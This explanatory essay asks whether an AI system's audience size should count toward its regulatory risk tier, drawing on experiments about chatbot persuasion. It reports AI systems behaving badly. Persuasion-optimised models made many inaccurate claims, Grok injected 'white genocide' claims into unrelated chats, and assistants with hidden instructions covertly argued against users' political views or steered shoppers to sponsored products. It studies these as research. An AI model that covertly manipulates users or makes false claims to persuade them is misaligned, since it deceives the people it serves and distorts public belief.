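# Should an AI system's audience help set its risk tier? Reach, persuasion and collective action

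## What does it mean to treat reach as a risk measure?

Governments and AI companies sort AI systems into risk tiers, which are levels in a law or company policy that determine which safety duties apply. A low tier might require little beyond documentation, while a high one might require outside testing, tighter security or a delay before release. They assign tiers mostly by capability, meaning what tests show a model can do when someone tries to make it do so. For instance, a developer might test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and add safeguards if it can.

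Reach is how many people an AI model or system affects in a given period. Some researchers think it should also help set risk tiers, and EU and Chinese rules already base some duties on it. The idea is most plausible for influence over what people believe and do, where small effects on each person could add up if enough people use the same system.

OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Estimates for AI as a whole vary widely. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives 17.8% of the world's working-age population for the first quarter of the year, or a little under a billion people. The market-research firm EMARKETER, in its *Worldwide GenAI Adoption Forecast 2026*, gives a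 figure of 2.39 billion people using generative AI each month. Part of the gap comes from method. Microsoft scales up from usage data on its own platforms, and Our World in Data, in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), warns of thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, an introduction from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, describes risk as an interaction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the process or activity that may cause loss. Exposure is the situation of people and property in the places where the hazard can occur, and vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to it. A flood in an empty valley is a hazard that harms nobody. The same flood in a town does less damage if the town has good embankments and a warning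 system.

*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) tells authors writing for the UN's climate panel to avoid "flood risk" if they have studied only how often or how severely floods occur. Damage can fall even as floods become more frequent, if people move away from the river or build better defences. More frequent floods still raise the risk if nothing else changes. Likewise, a more capable AI model is more dangerous, other things being equal.

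*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* applied the scheme to AI in 2022 as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. In its example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce risk by switching to safer chemicals, building far from any town, or giving the workers protective clothing. Later papers divide risk differently. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds "response", which includes preventive measures, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats exposure as part of vulnerability.

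Capability tests mainly measure the hazard. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies model capabilities as hazards because the same biological knowledge can be used for medicine or a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also says that testers have to draw out dangerous capabilities, including psychological manipulation, to assess certain hazards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed current practice and found that developers use capability tests to decide when a model needs safeguards, but cautioned that the results "alone cannot express risk". A persuasion test on human volunteers does measure some vulnerability, because the volunteers have vulnerabilities of their own. But Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluations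 with representative numbers of people are uncommon, and no test of this kind can show how many people will use the model a year later.

There are still decent reasons to rely on the hazard. Developers can test capability before release, when there is no audience to count. And for some dangers the number of users barely matters. If a model could guide someone through making a pathogen, one malicious user would be enough to expose everyone else. Persuasion is different because the people it might affect are the ones who see the system's output.

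### Counting the people affected

For influence, a simple formula does most of the work:

people affected = audience × share actually exposed × effect per exposed person

The audience is everyone who could encounter the system's output in the period. The share actually exposed is the fraction who encounter the relevant part of it, such as chatbot users who ask about an election or followers who read a post. The effect per exposed person is the change in the chance that someone ends up holding a belief or taking an action, compared with no exposure. This effect reflects both hazard and vulnerability, since it may be large because the system is persuasive or because the people are easy to persuade.

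Two invented systems show how the terms trade off. Their effects are in percentage points (pp), so a rise in support from 40% to 41% is 1 pp.

| Invented system | Audience | Share exposed | Effect per exposed person | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong persuader | 10,000 | 50% | 10 pp | 500 |
| Weak persuader | 100 million | 10% | 0.1 pp | 10,000 |

The weak system is a hundredth as persuasive as the other but moves twenty times as many people. A tier based only on persuasion tests would rank the two in the wrong order, at least by the number of people moved.

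Hardly anyone could check the effect assumed in this example. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need nearly four million participants in each group to reliably detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in a belief that about half of people hold. Anyone can get an alarming total by multiplying a tiny assumed effect by a huge audience, even if the true effect, and therefore the true total, is zero.

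The formula also measures how many people are affected but not how seriously. Ten thousand people who change their minds about a parking charge are probably a smaller problem than 500 who stop taking their medication. It doesn't distinguish harmful influence from good influence, such as a chatbot talking someone out of a false belief. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out. If a system pushes 6% of people one way and 5% the other, the average shift is 1 percentage point, although 11% have moved.

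### Reading the experiments

Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from randomised experiments. One standard way to report their results is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. Suppose researchers offer a political chatbot to 1,000 people chosen at random. Only 200 open it, and it raises support for some policy by 10 percentage points among those 200. The intent-to-treat effect is the average rise over all 1,000, which is 2 percentage points.

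The intent-to-treat effect already combines the last two terms of the formula (20% exposed × 10 pp = 2 pp). So the number of people affected is also the audience times the intent-to-treat effect, provided the wider public takes up the chatbot at the same rate as the people in the trial. Multiplying an intent-to-treat effect by the share exposed adjusts for non-users twice. If a study paid everyone to read the material, applying its effect to a whole population ignores the non-users.

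In other studies, people place themselves on a scale, and researchers report the average shift in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the answers are, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. This figure can't go straight into the formula, because a shift in the average doesn't show how many people changed sides. For answers that follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves about 4% of people across a line through the middle, but only about 0.6% across a line two SDs out. The same shift might therefore matter in a close referendum but do much less to recruit people to a fringe cause.

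### Direct users and indirect audiences

An AI system can get an audience in two ways. A widely used assistant can influence its own users when they ask it about the news, their health or how to vote. An operator can also use AI to reach people on other platforms, for example by running a few hundred social media accounts whose posts a model writes. The people who read those posts may never have opened an AI product.

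The most detailed proposal for measuring reach defines it as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. It comes from *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. People interact directly when they give a model input and get its response, whether by typing into a chatbot, uploading a document for analysis or sending requests through a programming interface. They are exposed indirectly when they encounter content or decisions produced with a model without using it themselves, for example by reading an AI-written article or scrolling through a feed that an AI system has arranged. The study leaves out indirect exposure because including it would put every internet user within reach of every major model, and the measure would no longer distinguish between models.

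That is a sensible choice for a regulator who needs a number, but it has an awkward consequence. An operator who generates posts for a million readers through one account with a model provider adds one user to the count. A tier based on direct users could therefore catch a popular homework helper and miss a propaganda campaign. So any figure for reach has to come with a statement of whether it counts direct users or indirect audiences. (Chin uses the word in yet another sense, for whether harm spills over onto people outside the activity that caused it.)

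Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about bias in ordinary use. A chat assistant might tend to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or give misleading answers about climate change. Any one conversation does little, but across millions of users these small distortions could shift what a society believes. This could happen without a frontier model and without anyone intending harm. Röttger and colleagues accept that such harm is likely to be less severe than harm from frontier capabilities, and that reach alone is not a plausible cause of catastrophe. Disaster researchers make a similar distinction between "extensive" risk, from frequent, low-severity events, and "intensive" risk, from rarer, severe ones.

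They also make the stronger claim that these harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", based on how widely people use the models. Wide use tells us about the audience term in the formula, but not about the effect per person.

### Network position and mobilisation

Audience size is the simplest of three measures that could help set a tier, and it counts everyone equally. Network position is where a person or account sits in a web of contacts, which affects how far the things they share can spread. A message seen by 1,000 journalists and local organisers could go on to reach a second audience much larger than the first, while the same message seen by 1,000 people with a dozen followers each may go no further.

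Mobilisation capacity is the ability to get many people to take the same action, such as signing, donating, voting or protesting. The formula leaves this out almost entirely, because it adds people up as though each acted alone. Ten thousand people who separately lose some confidence in their bank over a year will do the bank little harm, but if they all try to withdraw their savings on one morning, it may have a crisis. The difference comes from timing and a shared target, which an average change of opinion doesn't measure.

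### Persuasive systems and agentic systems

A system is persuasive to the extent that its output changes what people believe, feel or do, compared with what would have happened without it. A chatbot that millions of people agree with may have persuaded none of them, if they already agreed beforehand. Persuasion in this sense includes winning people over with accurate facts as well as deceiving them.

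A system is agentic to the extent that it can use tools to pursue a goal through a series of steps without a person directing each step. OpenAI's "dots", which it opened to more ChatGPT subscribers on 2 December 2026, are a current consumer example. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that work across a user's apps and take on continuing tasks. A dot might start a refund request once the user approves it, or help rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event.

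The volunteer event has one direct user but changes the weekends of perhaps thirty people. An agent's reach therefore depends not only on its user count but also on which accounts it can post from, whose addresses it holds, and what it may do without asking. If one copy of a model can only draft messages and another has the password to an account with two million followers, they will score the same on a persuasion test, even though the second can reach far more people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that assessors have to consider a system's abilities together with the tools and permissions it has in use. These tools and permissions can change after the first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete.

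### Replace, add, or trigger different duties

Reach could enter a tier system in different ways, and an argument for one often doesn't support another. It could replace capability, so that the audience alone would set the tier. This is the hardest version to defend, because a model with dangerous biological knowledge and few users would be in the lowest tier.

Reach could instead be added to capability, so that a large audience would move a moderately capable model up a tier. This would cover popular systems that capability tests miss. Röttger and colleagues warn that more providers would face a compliance burden, regulators would need expertise in social effects as well as technical safety, and the rules might lose their focus on what some see as the most critical risks.

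A large audience could instead trigger duties of its own. A company with a hundred million users might have to test for political bias and report its user numbers, while a company with a dangerous model would have to guard it against theft. Röttger and colleagues give this version some support by arguing that risks from reach need different methods of detection and mitigation. But the two sets of duties could overlap, since they also judged most of the obligations in a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models general enough to work for either kind of risk.

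## How much does one conversation with an AI change minds?

Researchers have measured the last term of the formula, the effect per exposed person, in several large experiments. A chatbot instructed to argue for a policy typically moves people by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. For a famous presidential candidate, the shift is about 2 or 3 points. More than half of it fades within a month.

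Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat. Papers often report the difference between the groups' average ratings in "percentage points", but it is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

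### Policies, candidates and human rivals

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments on this question. They tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults, using 707 political statements. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. They shifted people's views by an average of 9.4 points, or 15.2 among those who had initially disagreed with the statement.

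Some participants only read a 200-word argument that a model had written. OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted participants' views by 6.1 points with a written message and by about 9 in conversation. The figures for its successor, GPT-4.5, were 6.9 and 10.5. A short text thus had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, which matters for operators who post AI-written content without chatting with anyone. A smaller study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that neither interaction nor tailoring the message to the reader gave a clear gain over a generic message.

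People's views of candidates seem harder to shift than their views of policies. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election for a *Nature* study and randomly matched each of them with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the bot. In a commentary in the same journal, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with larger shifts among people who had opposed the bot's candidate.

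Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reported that opposing voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. Chats about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. One likely reason for the small US result is that American voters had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris. Earlier research on human persuasion, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that voters move more when they learn about less familiar candidates.

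*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders to test whether a person might do just as well in the same chat. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a person, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition. They chose the ten policy statements that everyone argued for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

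| Persuader | Average shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. Because the debaters picked statements they expected to argue well, the shifts are probably larger than they would be for randomly chosen policies. But the comparison between persuaders is fair because they all argued for the same statements.

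*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in the United States. In its first experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others chatted with a model that argued the same. Compared with a group that watched an unrelated video, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. These figures are changes in the share of people in favour, so unlike the average ratings, they can be used directly in the formula.

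The chatbots were also more persuasive than an advertisement against a higher minimum wage, shifting views by 13.6 percentage points compared with 5.9. This comparison is weaker, because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page and Chen and colleagues had to use an adjusted figure from an earlier study instead. The chats also took more of people's time. The median chatbot in the first experiment wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, so it isn't clear that AI was more persuasive per minute of attention.

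### How long the change lasts

A month after their chats with GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the shift remained after a month. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 participants, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People probably wouldn't keep up an answer for months just to please researchers, so the AI's remaining 1.9 points are decent evidence that some of them really changed their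 minds.

Across these studies, most of the effect seems to fade early and the rest more slowly. If 60% disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. An estimate of how many people a system affects therefore needs to specify how long after the conversation it applies. A chat that could matter a good deal in the week before a referendum could matter very little if it took place a year earlier.

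### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the *Science* experiments, the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each chat one of eight prompts. A prompt to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts for moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before making a case) did worse than the bare instruction. Across the prompts, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

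The contest with experts supports the same conclusion. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. This doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because length and speed changed too. But participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood.

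Post-training, the training developers do after a model has learned from a huge body of text, also affects how persuasive a model is. So does a related technique in which a second model scores at least a dozen possible replies and picks the one it predicts will persuade best. In the *Science* experiments, this technique added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open models. With it, a small open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Giving models personal information about the participant added about 0.4 points, which is surprisingly little given how much people have worried about personalised political messages.

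Chen and colleagues tested the same facts-and-evidence prompt but found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok but made OpenAI's GPT-5 much less persuasive. They also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with opinion change, while explicit sources and numbers had almost none. But the study didn't randomise these strategies, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest an action to someone who is already changing their mind.

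I think the case for factual claims is still stronger than the case for calls to action, because it rests partly on random assignment.

### What happens to accuracy

The prompts and training that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Across the *Science* experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78% under other prompts. Human fact-checkers had validated the AI fact-checker on a sample of claims.

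Hackenburg and colleagues also identified the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 if they had initially disagreed. Conversations in this group averaged 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

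The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may make false ones because it runs out of good ones. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

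Accuracy can also vary with the side a model argues for. Vargiu and Nai report that in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, across countries and models. Fact-checkers can also miss some misleading arguments. David Rand, a senior author on both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told AIhub that arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

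### How far do models differ?

If models are about equally persuasive, differences in their total influence come mostly from their audiences. If some are far more persuasive than others, capability matters more.

In 2024 there was a good case that the choice of model hardly mattered. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, had 24 models write short messages on ten US political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 adults. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's size, measured in parameters:

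effect in points ≈ 5.8 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 38 billion)

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds that much, and adding it again takes a model with 700 billion. The two leading commercial models in the study, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The leading models already did both perfectly, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of written messages to level off soon.

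Later results mostly support diminishing returns. In the *Science* experiments, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.5's written message did only 0.8 points better than GPT-4o's, despite an estimated fivefold difference in computation. So the 2024 forecast looks about right for written messages, but it didn't cover the persuasive power that conversation added.

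Size was a poor guide to differences among the leading models, though. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the 3.2 points Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. Grok 3, the largest model in that experiment by estimated computation, ranked third of four.

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in November 2025, gives a cleaner comparison of models from different companies. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on immigration or the minimum wage. The figures below are the percentage-point rise in the share of people taking the chatbot's side.

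| Model | Bare prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude was about 1.6 times as persuasive as Grok. The combined figures have wide margins of error, but Claude ranked first and Grok last on each issue separately. The prompt mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5 had the highest figure in the table under one prompt and nearly the lowest under the other. A persuasion score therefore describes a model with a particular set of instructions, and anyone who can write a prompt can change the score.

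Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their evidence is indirect, because they rely on an earlier study that found an older model no more persuasive than campaign material and didn't test old and new models side by side. Grok 4 was also the least persuasive of the four models, even though it scored about twice as high on a broad test of expert knowledge as an OpenAI model from three months earlier.

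These differences in persuasiveness are small next to differences in audience size, which matters for setting risk tiers. Suppose one assistant has 100 million users and another has 1 million, and the smaller one is 1.6 times as persuasive. If the same share of users discuss politics with each, the popular assistant still affects about 60 times as many people. Better persuasion could not close this gap, because even a perfect persuader can raise a group's average rating by only 50 points if it starts at 50. That is less than four times what the best models achieved against the expert humans. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues more generally that mass influence depends on how many people see a message as well as on how persuasive it is.

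This argument is weakened by the fact that every model in these experiments was told to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant may not push a view at all. Two assistants with equal scores on a persuasion test could affect their users very differently if one favours a political party by default and the other stays neutral. That difference comes from choices by the developer or operator, and neither a capability test nor a user count would detect it.

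Capability also matters at the low end. In the 2024 study, models that often wrote incoherent or off-topic messages had no estimated persuasive effect. Persuasive capability may be more useful as a threshold that a system has to pass before its audience counts than as a fine-grained score. Many models now pass it, including small ones that anyone can download.

### Paid attention

Paying people to take part in these experiments guaranteed the models an audience. Payment doesn't fully explain why people kept talking, since participants in the *Science* experiments could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. But they had already agreed to do a study, and no rival campaign was competing for their attention. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

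Campaign advertisements give a rough idea of how much this setting can inflate an effect. The immigration video raised support by 13.5 percentage points among people paid to watch it. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point. Some of that gap must come from measuring different outcomes, since people probably hold their opinions on college tuition less firmly than their choice of candidate. Some of it probably comes from having viewers' full attention and asking their opinion immediately afterwards.

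The finding that chatbots persuade more than advertisements is more reliable than the exact size of either effect, but it too applies only to people who have the conversation. A nine-minute chat about politics requires someone willing to keep typing, whereas an advertisement can reach people who would rather not see it.

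## What happens when people are not paid to listen?

People rarely have long political conversations with chatbots outside experiments. In an eight-week field experiment, an assistant that quietly argued against its users' views shifted those views about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as having two steps. A person must receive a message, by encountering it and paying enough attention to take it in, before they can accept or reject it. In the formula for people affected, receiving corresponds to the share exposed and accepting to the effect per exposed person. Experimenters who pay people to chat push the share exposed close to 100%, so they measure only the effect per exposed person.

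### What it costs to start a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps to find out whether a campaign could persuade voters more cheaply with chatbots or with advertisements. They ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total, then bought online advertisements to see how many strangers would agree to talk to a chatbot.

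The first experiment had 5,150 participants, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), which describes the version later published in a journal. Some watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. Whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI made no difference. In the second experiment, which used a newer Claude model and covered three policies, the chatbot again did no better than the video, this time real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

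Chen and colleagues then divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting change in that person's chance of supporting the policy.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, found through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, found through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
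| Chatbot, with users of the paid-survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The YouTube price came from campaign practitioners' experience in the 2024 election. For the second row, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. Running the model added about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on finding users. The published version gives almost the same range, $48 to $75.

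The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's laboratory effect would remain in a real YouTube campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% figure, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they didn't reduce the chatbot's effect.

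If neither method lost any of its effect, the advertisement would cost $1 per persuaded voter and the chatbot $48 to $74. If both lost the same share of their effect, the chatbot would still cost about 50 to 75 times as much. If the advertisement kept only 14% of its effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, still far less than the chatbot with its full laboratory effect.

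Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a person who types a reply has received at least part of the message, while a YouTube viewer can look at their phone until the advertisement ends. But the transcripts suggested that Prolific users were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta, so the full 5 points is probably too high for the Meta rows. The cheapest row also relies on paying people to listen. Newer models don't change the comparison much. In the 2026 comparison of seven models, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement for the same tuition policy, a small gain compared with a 50-fold difference in cost.

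Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots would be harder to scale even if they were cheaper. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 extra votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw an offer of $1 for a conversation, and only 73 wrote two or more messages. If half of all American adults saw the same offer and responded at the same rate, a campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

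They expected more votes from the Meta campaign than the 21,000 from a month of YouTube advertising, but the Meta campaign would also reach more people (130 million, compared with 42 million). The gain per person who saw an advertisement was about the same, at 0.05 percentage points for YouTube and 0.04 for Meta, even after the hundredfold cut to the YouTube effect. Inviting people to a conversation that moves them by 5 points gains no more votes than showing the same number of people an advertisement that moves them by 0.05, if fewer than 1% of those invited have the conversation.

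### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

A company with a popular assistant doesn't need to invite people to talk to it, because they already do. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were too blatant to go unnoticed, but a company could give its assistant subtler instructions. Unlike in survey experiments, users already trust the assistant, and it has many chances to persuade them.

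In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with an assistant they built. Like commercial products, it had web search, voice and file uploads, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

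Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. Another 1,422 got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive chat about UBI during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on any subject, so they were paid to use the assistant but not to consider UBI.

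The hidden instruction told the model to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. In those, it could add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. Otherwise, it had to leave the subject alone. The researchers chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to influence. Politicians rarely discuss it, so many people's views are probably weakly held, and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money.

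The eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, which the researchers treated as a hypothetical ballot measure, the intended side gained 1 percentage point from the covert argument and 21 from the open conversation.

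The figure of 1 percentage point has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. The 0.034 SD estimate only narrowly passed the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues had preregistered, and their weekly surveys showed no detectable effect or clear upward trend. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that any covert effect was small than that there was one.

### Missing exposure and thin exposure

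The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group. After five weeks, a third of the group had encountered a mention, although Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to. They then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic conversations on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered at least one mention.

If the mentions affected only people who saw one, the effect was about 0.057 SD per exposed person (0.034 divided by 0.60). Velez and colleagues calculated 0.068 SD, counting only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The covert instruction raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. Both estimates are less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation.

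The tenfold gap therefore combines a factor of about two from people who never heard the argument with a factor of about five from its weaker effect on those who did. Even if everyone had shifted as much as the people who heard it, the average shift would have been only about 0.07 SD.

One reason for the weak effect is that a passing remark contains little argument. The sentences naming UBI had a median total of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. That fits the laboratory finding that models persuade best when they make many factual claims. More remarks didn't seem to strengthen the effect. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger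 for people with more predicted openings. Two brief remarks are still very few, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of fifty.

The timing of the surveys also makes the gap look larger than it would be some weeks later. Participants gave their views on UBI immediately after the open chat, while some in the covert group had last seen a mention weeks earlier. Opinion shifts measured in the laboratory typically shrink by around 60% in a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, only about twice the covert effect per recipient. Velez and colleagues did not directly measure how long either effect lasted. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small.

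They did look separately at the 24% of respondents who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. In that group, the covert effect per recipient was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants' own use of the assistant determined who was in the group, but it suggests that fading explains part of the gap.

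### Changing the subject or answering a question

Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain the result. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. A hidden instruction made half of the assistants argue that social media is good for mental health, while the others gave a balanced account. The hidden slant moved opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the remaining effect was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

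The two tests differ in topic and comparison group, and the researchers hadn't registered the social media test in advance. Still, a slant that lasted about a week had several times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about UBI. The most likely reason is that the participants had come to talk about social media. A company may have much more influence by slanting answers to questions its users already ask than by trying to change the subject.

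A chatbot can also become less persuasive when it hides its intent. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that steered shoppers towards sponsored products. About 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot could persuade freely. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 55.5% still did, a drop too small to be statistically significant. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%.

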